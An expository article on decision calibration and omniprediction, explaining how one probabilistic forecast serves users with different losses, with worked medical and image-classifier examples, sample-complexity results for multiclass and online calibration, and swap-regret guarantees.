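# Decision calibration and omniprediction: forecasts that many different users can act on

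## One forecast, many users: the basic ideas

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each possible outcome, such as a 30% chance that a patient has a certain disease. Often many people use the same forecast but face different choices and different potential losses. In 2021, machine learning researchers proposed two standards for such forecasts, decision calibration and omniprediction. Decision calibration requires that, for every user in a stated class, the losses calculated from the forecasts match the losses the user then incurs. Omniprediction requires that a single forecaster, with a fixed adjustment for each user's losses, do about as well as the best decision rule in some benchmark class. Both build on calibration, an older idea from the forecasting literature, which requires that events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time.

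### From a forecast to an action

Suppose two doctors read the same 30% forecast for the same patient. One is deciding whether to order a cheap blood test, the other whether to operate. Write y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the patient has the disease and y = 0 if not. An action a is anything the user can choose to do, and a loss function ℓ(a, y) gives the cost of each action under each outcome. Here are some invented losses, between 0 and 1, on each doctor's own scale:

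| User | Action | Loss if ill | Loss if well | Expected loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Test | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| First doctor | Do not test | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Second doctor | Operate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Second doctor | Do not operate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

The last column gives each action's expected loss, weighting the two losses by 0.3 and 0.7. A user's best response to a forecast is the action with the lowest expected loss if the forecast is true. So although the doctors agree about the patient's chances, the first orders the test and the second does not, and neither is making a mistake.

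With only two actions, the whole loss table boils down to one number. Let B be what acting saves if the patient is ill, and H what acting costs if the patient is well. At a forecast of p, acting lowers the expected loss by pB − (1 − p)H. That is positive exactly when

p > c, where c = H / (B + H).

The rule is therefore "act if the probability exceeds c", where c is 0.1 for the first doctor and 0.5 for the second. This rule has long been known in medicine as the threshold model. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write c as 1/(1 + B/H) in *The threshold model revisited*.

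In practice, thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Thresholds can also differ between people facing the same decision. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compared a model that forecasts the risk of significant prostate cancer with a standard cutoff for ordering a biopsy. If patients had accepted a biopsy at a forecast risk of 20% or more, they would have avoided 31 biopsies with no additional cancers missed. At a threshold of 30%, they would have avoided 65 biopsies, but 6 more cancers would have been missed. The forecast alone cannot determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how a patient weighs a needless biopsy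 against a missed cancer.

### When a user can take the forecast at face value

All of this assumes that the user can treat 30% as a real probability. Write x for the information about a case and f(x) for the forecast that a forecaster f issues for it. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value v that it issues,

E[y | f(x) = v] = v.

When forecasts are calibrated, the disease turns up in 30% of the cases with a forecast of 30%. This is a claim about groups of patients. As Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) point out in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, no two patients have exactly the same medical history, so nobody can check an individual's probability against a frequency, but we can check averages over groups. Two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same case because each sorts the cases into different groups.

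When forecasts are calibrated, the average loss a user computes from them equals the average loss the user incurs, and no other way of turning those forecasts into actions would have given a lower average loss. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these properties "no surprises" and "no regrets". Both hold for every loss function at once.

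The harm from a miscalibrated forecast depends on who uses it. Suppose that only 5% of the patients with a 30% forecast are ill. The first doctor still orders tests, for an average loss of 0.095, when skipping them would have reduced the average loss to 0.045. The second doctor would not have operated anyway, so the error does no harm there. If 55% of the patients are ill instead, the first doctor is right to test, but the second should have operated.

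The usual measure of how far a forecaster is from calibrated is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a forecast and the frequency that goes with it:

e = E| E[y | f(x)] − f(x) |.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half. If it rains on 30% of the "20%" days, and the 80% forecasts are accurate, then e is half of 0.1, or 0.05.

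This number puts a ceiling on what any user can lose. Take a user whose losses lie between 0 and 1, and look only at the cases with forecast p. Let q be the true frequency of y = 1 among them, and let L(a, q) = qℓ(a, 1) + (1 − q)ℓ(a, 0) be the average loss from action a. Putting p in place of q changes this by (q − p)(ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)), which is never larger than |q − p|. Now let a* be the best response to p, and let b be whatever action some rival rule picks on seeing p. Then

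L(a*, q) ≤ L(a*, p) + |q − p| ≤ L(b, p) + |q − p| ≤ L(b, q) + 2|q − p|.

The outer steps replace one probability with the other, and the middle step holds because a* is the best response to p. The average of |q − p| over all the forecasts is e. So a user who best responds loses, on average, at most 2e more than they would under any other rule that uses only the forecast.

The factor of 2 in the bound cannot be reduced. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) describe a forecaster that always predicts 1/2 for an event whose true probability is 1/2 + ε. A user who loses 1 for each wrong guess, and who guesses "no" when the forecast is 1/2, is wrong with probability 1/2 + ε. Guessing "yes" would have reduced this to 1/2 − ε, so a calibration error of ε gives the user an avoidable loss of 2ε. Most users lose much less than the bound allows. In the example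 of the two doctors, the calibration error was 0.25, so the bound allows an avoidable loss of 0.5, but the doctor who was harmed lost 0.05.

Awkwardly, the measure can jump when the forecasts change only slightly. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and y is always 0 in one and always 1 in the other. A forecaster that issues 0.5 for both has no calibration error. If it instead issues 0.49 for the first kind and 0.51 for the second, both forecasts move closer to the outcomes, but the error rises to 0.49.

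### Calibrated and useless

The forecaster that issued 0.5 for both kinds of case was forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. A forecaster that always does this is perfectly calibrated, because every case gets the same forecast and that forecast equals the frequency of the event across all cases.

In the example of the two doctors, if half of all patients have a 5% risk and the other half a 55% risk, a forecaster that issues 30% for everyone has e = 0. The first doctor then tests every patient, at an average loss of 0.07. Separate forecasts for the two halves would let that doctor test only the high-risk half and reduce the average loss to 0.045. The second doctor never operates and has an average loss of 0.15, which separate forecasts would reduce to 0.125.

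This is consistent with the 2e bound, which compares a user only with rules based on the same forecast. If the forecast never changes, the action under those rules can't change either. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, makes the related point that acting on a calibrated forecast is optimal on average over cases, but not necessarily in each one.

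### Why training for one loss fails other users

So a forecaster also has to be accurate. The usual way to achieve this is to choose a loss and train the forecaster to minimize it, but choosing the loss is difficult.

The best single-number forecast depends on the loss used to score it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated the price of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician won easily on squared error. But the pessimist came out just ahead on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist won on relative error, which divides each miss by the forecast. The mean minimizes expected squared error, while the median minimizes expected absolute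 error, and the two differ in skewed data. Gneiting concludes that the forecaster needs to know the loss in advance, or at least which feature of the distribution to report. This is sound advice for one user, but it doesn't help much when there are many users or when nobody knows yet who they will be.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) use a smaller example in *Omnipredictors*. With probability 0.6 the outcome is uniform between 0.8 and 1, and otherwise it is 0. The mean is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 (the paper misprints it as 0.45). The median is about 0.83, because outcomes at 0 supply 0.4 of the probability and the remaining 0.1 needed to reach one half takes up the first sixth of the interval from 0.8 to 1. A user with absolute loss who acts on the mean loses 0.43 on average, compared with 0.38 for acting on the median. A user with squared loss who acts on the median loses 0.28 on average, instead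 of 0.20 with the mean.

Neither user can work out the median from the mean alone, or the mean from the median alone. For example, an outcome that is always exactly 0.54 has the same mean as this one but a very different median.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a single probability describes the whole distribution, so a forecast avoids the problem if training produces that probability. Training on absolute loss instead produces the median, which is always 0 or 1 for such an outcome. Patients with probabilities of 5% and 30% both get a forecast of 0, but the first doctor, whose threshold is 10%, needs to tell them apart.

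A second difficulty arises when training can only choose among simple rules. In another example from Gopalan and colleagues, each case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user with threshold c should act when (1 − c)x₁ is greater than cx₂. The boundary is the line x₂ = x₁ for c = 0.5 and x₂ = 9x₁ for c = 0.1, so users with different thresholds need lines with different slopes. Someone who has only the score that was best for one user cannot recover the other users' lines by rescaling it, because rescaling does not change the slope. Omnipredictors are meant to solve this problem.

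A loss on forecasts is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. For yes-or-no outcomes, squared error, (p − y)², is proper, but absolute error is not.

Proper losses have a long history in meteorology, where Glenn Brier introduced squared error in 1950 as a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The choice among them still matters. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that different proper losses can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimizing a single proper loss, such as squared error, cannot guarantee low regret for every user.

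Any user's loss function defines a proper loss if the user best responds to the forecast: a forecast p has loss ℓ(a*(p), y). This loss is proper because a user who best responds has the lowest average loss when given the true probability. For the first doctor, a forecast above 0.1 gives a loss of 0.1 if the patient is well, and a forecast below 0.1 gives a loss of 0.9 if the patient is ill. So a guarantee that holds for every proper loss also holds for every user who best responds.

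### One formula for many standards

A single formula can express calibration and most of its relatives:

E[w(f(x))(y − f(x))] = 0.

The term y − f(x) is the forecast error. The function w, called a test function, gives each error a weight that depends on the forecast, and the condition is that the weighted errors average to zero. Each standard is defined by the test functions it includes.

If w is 1 everywhere, the formula requires only that the average forecast equal the base rate. If w is 1 when the forecast is exactly 0.3 and 0 otherwise, it requires calibration at 0.3, and including one such function for every possible forecast gives full calibration. The calibration error e is the largest value the left-hand side can reach when w may take any values between −1 and 1. The w that reaches it is +1 where the average outcome is above the forecast and −1 where it is below.

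Users supply test functions of their own. Since y is 0 or 1, the loss ℓ(a, y) equals ℓ(a, 0) + y(ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)). The gap between the average loss a user suffers and the average loss the user computed from the forecasts is therefore the left-hand side of the formula, with

w(p) = ℓ(a*(p), 1) − ℓ(a*(p), 0).

For the first doctor, this weight takes only two values: −0.1 at forecasts above 0.1, where the doctor tests, and 0.9 below. That doctor won't be surprised if the errors average to zero above the threshold and, separately, below it, even if the forecaster is badly calibrated at particular values within each range. Decision calibration builds on this observation.

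No weight of the form w(f(x)) can detect the base-rate forecaster's errors, because its forecast is constant and its errors average to zero. The weight must also depend directly on x. If the weight is 1 for the high-risk half of the patients and 0 for the rest, the average weighted error is 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.30) = 0.125, which is not zero. Omniprediction uses tests of this wider kind. A longer list of tests protects more users but takes more data to pass, and passing the full list is infeasible when outcomes are complex.

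## Why full calibration is out of reach for complex outcomes

A yes-or-no forecast is a single number. When there are k possible outcomes, such as k diseases that a patient might have, a forecast is a list of k probabilities that add up to 1. Write the outcome y as a list too, with a 1 for whichever outcome occurred and a 0 for the rest. Full calibration then has the same form as before. For every list v that the forecaster issues,

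E[y | f(x) = v] = v.

Full calibration requires that among all cases with the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three outcomes occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The "no surprises" and "no regrets" properties carry over, and so does expected calibration error, which now adds up the gaps between forecast and frequency over the k outcomes. Full calibration is difficult because of the number of different forecasts.

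### Counting the forecasts

Suppose a forecaster rounds every probability to a multiple of 10%. With two outcomes it has 11 possible forecasts, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With k outcomes and steps of 1/m, the number is the binomial coefficient

C(m + k − 1, k − 1).

If probabilities are given in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible forecasts for three outcomes, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. The obvious way to check calibration is to group the cases that received the same forecast and compare how often each outcome occurred with its forecast probability. If it takes 100 cases to estimate the frequencies for one forecast to within about five percentage points, checking a forecaster that uses all 92,378 equally often takes more than 9 million cases.

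Steps of 10% also become too coarse beyond ten outcomes, because the average probability is then below 10%. If the steps shrink to 1/k for k outcomes, the number of possible forecasts almost quadruples with each added outcome and reaches 69 billion at k = 20.

No forecaster has to use every possible list of probabilities, and the base-rate forecaster uses only one. But a forecaster that tells many kinds of case apart needs many different lists, so informative forecasters are harder to check.

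### Why no clever check avoids the problem

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that every method of telling a fully calibrated forecaster from a badly calibrated one needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with k. The difficulty is therefore not limited to methods that estimate each frequency separately.

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts which of 100 outcomes will occur. The outcomes are arranged in 50 pairs, and in each pair the forecaster gives one outcome a 1.5% chance and the other 0.5%. There are 2⁵⁰ such forecasts, about 10¹⁵, and the forecaster uses them all equally often. In a calibrated world, the outcome is drawn from the forecast anew each time. In a rigged world, an outcome is drawn only once for each forecast, and that same outcome follows the forecast every time. Forecasts in the rigged world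 give a chance of 1.5% or less to an outcome that is certain to happen, so their calibration is about as bad as it can be.

An auditor can tell the two worlds apart only by seeing the same forecast more than once, because in both worlds each outcome on its own looks like a draw from its forecast. As in the birthday paradox, repeats become likely once the number of cases approaches the square root of the number of distinct forecasts, here 2²⁵ or about 34 million. After a million cases, the chance of any repeat is less than 1 in 2,000.

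One might object that expected calibration error is too jumpy a measure for this purpose. Perhaps someone could merge similar forecasts in the rigged world, so that their outcomes average out, and restore calibration while barely changing the forecasts. The proof blocks this by using forecasts that are far apart. It also measures miscalibration differently, by the average distance α (added up over outcomes) that the forecasts would have to move to become fully calibrated. Take any method that accepts every fully calibrated forecaster and rejects every forecaster at distance α or more, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. Once k is large enough, the method needs

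n ≥ (c/α)^((k−1)/2)

cases, where c is a fixed positive constant. There is room for about (c/α)^(k−1) well-separated forecasts, and the birthday argument takes the square root. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that the same kind of bound holds even if the auditor uses only test functions that change gradually as the forecast changes.

This worst-case result rules out a check that works for every forecaster, but someone who knows that a forecaster uses only a few hundred different lists can still check each one.

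### The cost of calibration within groups

The theorem also leaves open how hard it is to build a calibrated forecaster from scratch. If calibration is the only requirement, this is easy, because always forecasting the population's base rates is enough. That forecast may not satisfy multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a given collection of groups, because the population's base rates can be badly wrong for a group.

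Researchers usually measure multicalibration error by the expected calibration error of the worst group, weighted by the group's share of the cases. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* that bringing this error down to ε takes about ε⁻³ cases for yes-or-no outcomes, compared with ε⁻² for ordinary calibration. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that a forecast with d free numbers takes about ε⁻⁽ᵈ⁺²⁾ cases. A list of k probabilities that add up to 1 has k − 1 free numbers, so a forecast over k possible outcomes takes about ε⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ cases.

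| Possible outcomes | Cases needed | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | ε⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | ε⁻¹¹ | 100 billion | 205 trillion |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how fast the required data set grows but not how large it would have to be in practice.

The exponents come from the number of tests. The tests that determine expected calibration error weight each possible forecast by +1 or −1, so N possible forecasts for a yes-or-no outcome make 2^N tests. Collina and colleagues explain in their tutorial on calibration that learning a forecaster that passes a finite list of tests to within ε takes about log(number of tests)/ε² cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, a grid fine enough for accuracy ε has about 1/ε forecasts, so the logarithm is about 1/ε and the number of cases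 needed is about ε⁻³. With k outcomes, the grid has about ε^−(k−1) forecasts, and the number of cases needed is about ε^−(k+1).

This argument gives a number of cases that is enough. To show that fewer will not do, Collina, Lu and colleagues turn forecasting into a decoding problem:

- There are m equally common kinds of case, and the true probability rises from one kind to the next like a staircase. A hidden code nudges the steps up or down by about 1/m.
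- Any single forecast is too high for the kinds of case below some point on the staircase and too low for those above it. The researchers choose groups that can pick out, approximately, the cases on either side of any such point. A forecaster with a small error in every group must therefore be close to the true probabilities.
- A forecaster whose average error is well below 1/m gives away the code. But there are exponentially many codes, so identifying the right one takes about m bits of information, and each case supplies only about 1/m² bits, because a nudge of 1/m barely changes the odds. So the forecaster must have seen at least about m³ cases. Since m can be nearly as large as 1/ε, this is about ε⁻³.

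With more outcomes, the staircase becomes a grid with m^(k−1) kinds of case, and the same count gives m^(k+1).

The bound requires the number of groups to grow as ε shrinks, but only like a power of log(1/ε). With a fixed number of yes-or-no groups, |G|, the forecaster can split the population into at most 2^|G| cells according to which groups each case belongs to, and forecast the observed frequency in each cell. For yes-or-no outcomes this takes about 2^|G|/ε² cases, so a user who cares about three or four groups can get calibration in all of them from fairly few cases.

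The first algorithms to need only about ε⁻³ cases randomized their forecasts, so two identical patients could receive different probabilities. The best deterministic methods needed about ε⁻⁶ cases until *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) presented one that needs only about ε⁻³.

### Forecasts made in sequence

So far, all the cases have come from one fixed population. A weather service instead issues a forecast every day, and tomorrow's weather may not follow the patterns of the past. Researchers study the worst case as a game. On each of T rounds the forecaster announces a probability, and an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and all the earlier rounds picks the outcome. The total calibration error adds up, over all the values the forecaster has used, how far the outcomes strayed from that value:

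Err = Σᵥ | Σ (pₜ − yₜ) |,

where the inner sum runs over the rounds t on which the forecast pₜ was v.

A forecaster without randomness always loses this game. The adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and errors on days with the same forecast never cancel, so the total error is at least T/2. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by drawing its forecasts at random, if the adversary has to choose before seeing the draw. The total error then grows more slowly than T.

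For a long time the best known rate was T^(2/3). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives a simple explanation. A forecaster that knows the true chance of rain each day could round it to one of m values. Rounding adds an error of up to about 1/m per round, or T/m over T rounds. Random variation adds more error, because if the forecaster uses a value n times, the number of rainy days differs from its expectation by about √n. With m values used T/m times each, this comes to m√(T/m) = √(mT). The two errors balance when m = T^(1/3), which makes the total about T^(2/3). A minimax argument shows that a forecaster that doesn't know the true chances can do as well.

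When a forecaster minimizes a single loss, its regret, the extra loss compared with the best rule in a benchmark class, needs to grow only like √T. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that an adversary can force calibration error to grow faster, like T^0.528. Dagan and colleagues later raised the exponent to 0.54389. They also showed that the forecaster can do very slightly better than T^(2/3) by deliberately misstating the chances so that errors at the same forecast value cancel out.

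For plain yes-or-no calibration, the proven gap above √T is small. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000, T^0.54389 is about 1,800, and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The true rate lies between T^0.54389 and T^(2/3).

For multicalibration, the rate at which the error must grow is known. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that it must grow like T^(2/3), even with only three groups, as long as the groups can depend on the forecast as well as the case. One group contains the rounds where the forecast is well above the true chance, another those where it is well below, and the third those where it is about right. Errors in opposite directions fall into different groups, so they can't cancel. A forecaster that often misstates the chances accumulates error in one of the first two groups, while one that usually gets them about right accumulates √(mT) of random error in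 the third.

Calibration error shrinks much more slowly when there are more possible outcomes. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) note in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* that the rate becomes T^(k/(k+1)). The average error per round therefore shrinks only like T^(−1/(k+1)), and reducing it to ε takes about ε^−(k+1) rounds, the same as the number of cases needed when they come from a fixed population. Huang and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word fragment in a text, which has many thousands of possible outcomes.

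Their algorithm does better when the true probabilities vary in only a few ways. Suppose ten outcomes always follow a mixture of two fixed patterns, and only the proportions of the mixture change. The lists of true probabilities then lie on a line, which has dimension s = 1. The algorithm's average error is about (k/T)^(1/(s+2)), so reaching 0.1 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. If the probabilities can vary freely, s is 9 and the same formula gives a trillion rounds. The algorithm does not need to know the patterns in advance, and no algorithm can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The theorem does not establish how often real sequences are this simple.

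Full calibration is easier to achieve when it isn't also required within groups. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, proved that for any fixed level of accuracy, a forecaster can then achieve it against an adversary in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes, k. This is consistent with the exponential bound of Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, because their auditor has to judge whatever forecaster it is given, while Peng's forecaster chooses its own forecasts, builds them from averages of past outcomes, and doesn't have to tell cases apart. But if the permitted error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, or to any fixed power of it, the number of rounds must grow faster than any polynomial in k.

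*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) calls the slow rate of sequential calibration a "calibration bottleneck". It shows that a forecaster can avoid this bottleneck and still keep regret to about √T over T rounds for a broad class of losses at once, so many users don't need full calibration.

### Cheaper checks and what they miss

People often replace full calibration with checks that look at one probability at a time. Classwise calibration checks each outcome separately. Among all the cases where the forecast gives "cat" a 40% chance, 40% must be cats, regardless of the probabilities given to the other outcomes. Confidence calibration checks only the outcome with the highest probability. Among all the cases where that probability is 40%, the most likely outcome must occur 40% of the time. Top-label calibration is slightly stricter. It groups the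 cases by which outcome is most likely and applies the same check within each group.

These checks are easier because none of them involves the whole list of probabilities. With ten outcomes and probabilities in steps of 10%, classwise calibration involves checking at most 110 frequencies, compared with 92,378 possible forecasts for full calibration.

But they can miss errors that matter to users. Suppose an image classifier issues four forecasts equally often:

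| Forecast (cat, dog, car, boat) | True frequencies | Forecast for "cat or dog" | True frequency of "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 80% | 100% |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | 50% | 40% |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | 50% | 40% |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | 20% | 20% |

Each class is perfectly calibrated on its own. The forecast for "cat" is 40% in the first two rows, where the true frequencies of 50% and 30% average to 40%. In the other two rows, both the forecast and the frequency are 10%. The same arithmetic works for dogs, cars and boats. The forecaster also passes confidence calibration if it picks its favorite at random when two outcomes tie. The favorite always has a 40% forecast, and it is right 50%, 35%, 35% and 40% of the time in the four rows, which averages to 40%.

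A user who only wants to know whether the picture shows an animal might add the probabilities for cat and dog. The picture always shows an animal when the sum is 80%, but only 40% of the time when the sum is 50%. Classwise calibration controls each probability but not their sum, a weakness that Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum also illustrate with cats and dogs.

The error can increase a user's loss. Suppose acting on an animal reduces the loss by 0.55 and acting on a vehicle raises it by 0.45, so the threshold is 45%. The user acts on both of the 50% forecasts, although the true frequency of 40% is below the threshold. Each of these actions raises the expected loss by 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.05. A user with a threshold of 60% acts only on the 80% forecast. That is the right decision, but this user expects one action in five to be a mistake, when none are.

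Also checking "cat or dog" would catch this error, but other users will care about other combinations, and 100 outcomes have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that an auditor can cover all of these subsets by using test functions that change gradually with the forecast probability of the subset. For a fixed error α, the number of cases and the computing time then grow polynomially with k, with an exponent that depends on 1/α. The bound on computing time relies on this gradual change. Users with a threshold, like the two above, switch abruptly from one action to another. Tests that switch as abruptly do not require an exponential number of cases, but auditing them is believed to be computationally infeasible in general.

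## Decision calibration: what it requires and what it promises

As the first section showed, users who act on a threshold can estimate their average loss correctly without full calibration, as long as the errors average to zero on each side of the threshold. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) builds on this observation to define a weaker standard, decision calibration. Its example is a company that trains one model to recognize skin diseases from photographs and sells it to many hospitals. The hospitals have different treatments and losses, which the company doesn't know. The company can still promise decision calibration to every hospital in a stated class.

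### Real and simulated outcomes

A decision rule δ turns a forecast into an action. Suppose a hospital wants to know what a rule will cost. It can take each patient's forecast, draw a simulated outcome ŷ from it, as if rolling a weighted die, and average the losses. This takes no information about what the patients really had, which helps because hospitals often never find out. A forecaster is decision-calibrated for a class of loss functions and decision rules if this calculation gives the right answer for every loss ℓ and rule δ in the class:

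E[ℓ(δ(f(x)), ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(f(x)), y)].

The left-hand side is the simulated loss and the right-hand side is the real one. Collina and colleagues use the name "Optimistica" for the imaginary world in which every outcome is drawn from its forecast. Users who look only at their average losses can't tell Optimistica from the real world if the forecaster is decision-calibrated for them.

The rules in the class are normally the best responses of all its users, and the definition pairs each user's losses with every rule in the class. The forecasts must therefore also correctly estimate the average loss a doctor would have if she followed another doctor's rule. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) could find no convincing reason for this requirement, and their version pairs each loss only with its own best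 response.

One reason is that a user can estimate their own loss perfectly and still act badly. The second doctor from the first section, for example, loses 0.5 for operating on a healthy patient and 0.5 for not operating on an ill one. Suppose half the patients get a forecast of 60% but only 40% of them are ill, and the other half get a forecast of 40% but only 20% of them are ill.

| Forecast | True frequency | Action | Simulated loss | Real loss |
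|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Operate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 20% | Do not operate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The doctor's estimate is exactly right because the two errors cancel. But never operating would have reduced the average loss to 0.15. A more cautious colleague, who operates only when the forecast is above 70%, would never have operated. The forecasts imply that copying this colleague would give an average loss of 0.25 instead of 0.15, so the forecaster fails the original definition once the class includes the colleague.

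### The two promises

Let δ* be a user's best response and δ′ the best response of anyone else in the class with the same set of actions. Measure both by the first user's losses. Then

real loss of δ* = simulated loss of δ* ≤ simulated loss of δ′ = real loss of δ′.

Both equalities follow from decision calibration. The inequality holds because the simulated outcomes are drawn from the forecasts, and when the forecasts are correct, no decision rule does better on average than the best response.

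The first equality means that the user knows the average loss in advance, which Zhao and colleagues call accurate loss estimation. The whole chain means that the user would not have done better with another user's rule. Zhao and colleagues call this "no regret", although it covers fewer alternative rules than the "no regrets" property of full calibration, which covers every rule based on the forecast.

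### Unbiased wherever the action is the same

There is an equivalent condition that is easier to check and doesn't mention losses. For each action a, write ℓₐ for the list of its losses under the k possible outcomes. If a forecast v is true, the expected loss from a is v·ℓₐ, which multiplies each probability by the matching loss and adds up the results. The real loss of a rule δ minus its simulated loss is therefore

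Σₐ E[(y − f(x)) · 1{δ(f(x)) = a}] · ℓₐ,

where 1{δ(f(x)) = a} equals 1 in the cases where the rule picks a and 0 in the rest. Each expectation is a list of k average errors, one for each outcome.

If all these lists are zero, the gap is zero whatever the losses are. Conversely, suppose the list for some action is not zero. Some user could have losses for that action equal to the list itself and no losses for the others. The gap for that user is the sum of the squared errors, which is positive. So if the class contains every loss function with K actions, decision calibration holds exactly when

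E[(y − f(x)) · 1{δ(f(x)) = a}] = 0

for every action a and every best-response rule δ in the class. In other words, among all the cases where the forecasts recommend the same action to a user, the average forecast must equal the true frequencies. This is the general formula from the first section, with a test function that is 1 where the forecast recommends a and 0 elsewhere. The doctor in the table would have failed this test for both actions.

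Derr and colleagues describe a real forecaster that fails a test of this kind. Wisconsin's public schools sorted students into high, medium and low risk using forecasts of whether they would graduate on time. The average forecast within these categories did not match the graduation rate. High-risk students graduated less often than the others, so the authorities could use the categories to rank students. But they could not rely on the forecasts to estimate how many students in each category would drop out.

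### No swap regret

Unbiasedness also protects a user from a particular kind of mistake. Swap regret is how much a user could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another:

Σₐ max_b E[(ℓ(a, y) − ℓ(b, y)) · 1{δ(f(x)) = a}].

*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) credits the definition of swap regret to Blum and Mansour (2007). If a doctor has no swap regret, antibiotics were the best single choice on average for the patients who got them, and surgery was the best for those who had it.

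In the proof, action a is at least as good as b under a forecast v when v·ℓₐ ≤ v·ℓ_b. This inequality is linear in v, so if it holds for each of several forecasts, it also holds for their average. So if a is the best response to every forecast in a group, it is also the best response to the group's average forecast. Because the forecasts are unbiased over the cases where the user chose a, their average equals the true frequencies in those cases, and no other single action would have done better there.

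This argument needs only one test for each of the user's actions. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, point out that this requirement is weaker than full calibration but depends on the user's losses. Full calibration is the extreme case. Bairaktari and colleagues note that a forecaster is fully calibrated exactly when no user who best responds has any swap regret.

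### Collapsing the forecasts for one user

Zhao and colleagues use the same averages to turn a decision-calibrated forecaster into a fully calibrated one for any single user. They replace each forecast with the average of all the forecasts that recommend the same action to that user. A user with K actions then gets at most K different forecasts. Each matches the true outcome frequencies among the cases that receive it, so the new forecaster is fully calibrated. It also recommends the same action as before in every case.

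A hospital with three treatments could therefore use just three calibrated forecasts, even if the original forecaster used all 92,378 possible lists of ten probabilities in steps of 10%. Another hospital would group the original forecasts differently, so the forecaster has to keep them in full detail.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that decision calibration is as strong as full calibration for users with few actions. The collapsed forecast is calibrated, but averaging erases distinctions that a better rule might have used. For example, a user of the image classifier from the previous section with a threshold of 45% for "cat or dog" acts on the first three of its four forecasts. Those three forecasts average (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), which matches the true frequencies, and the fourth forecast is exactly right. This user therefore estimates their loss correctly and has no swap regret. But acting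 only on the 80% forecast, and not on the two 50% forecasts, would have lowered their average loss by 0.025. Collapsing replaces all three forecasts with the same average, so no rule that uses the collapsed forecast can separate them.

### Older standards as promises to particular users

Each of the calibration standards in the previous section turns out to be decision calibration for a certain class of users.

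| Standard | Users it protects |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Those who either name an outcome or say "I don't know" at a fixed cost |
| Classwise calibration | Those who say whether one particular outcome will occur, or abstain |
| Full calibration | Everyone, with any number of actions |

For confidence calibration, suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and "I don't know" has a loss of β. The user names the most likely outcome when its forecast probability is above 1 − β. If β is 0.3, then across all cases where that probability is above 70%, its average must match how often the most likely outcome occurs. If this holds for every threshold, it also holds for the cases between any two thresholds, and shrinking the interval gives calibration at each value. Classwise calibration works in much the same way, but the thresholds apply to one outcome at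 a time and depend on the losses for false alarms and misses.

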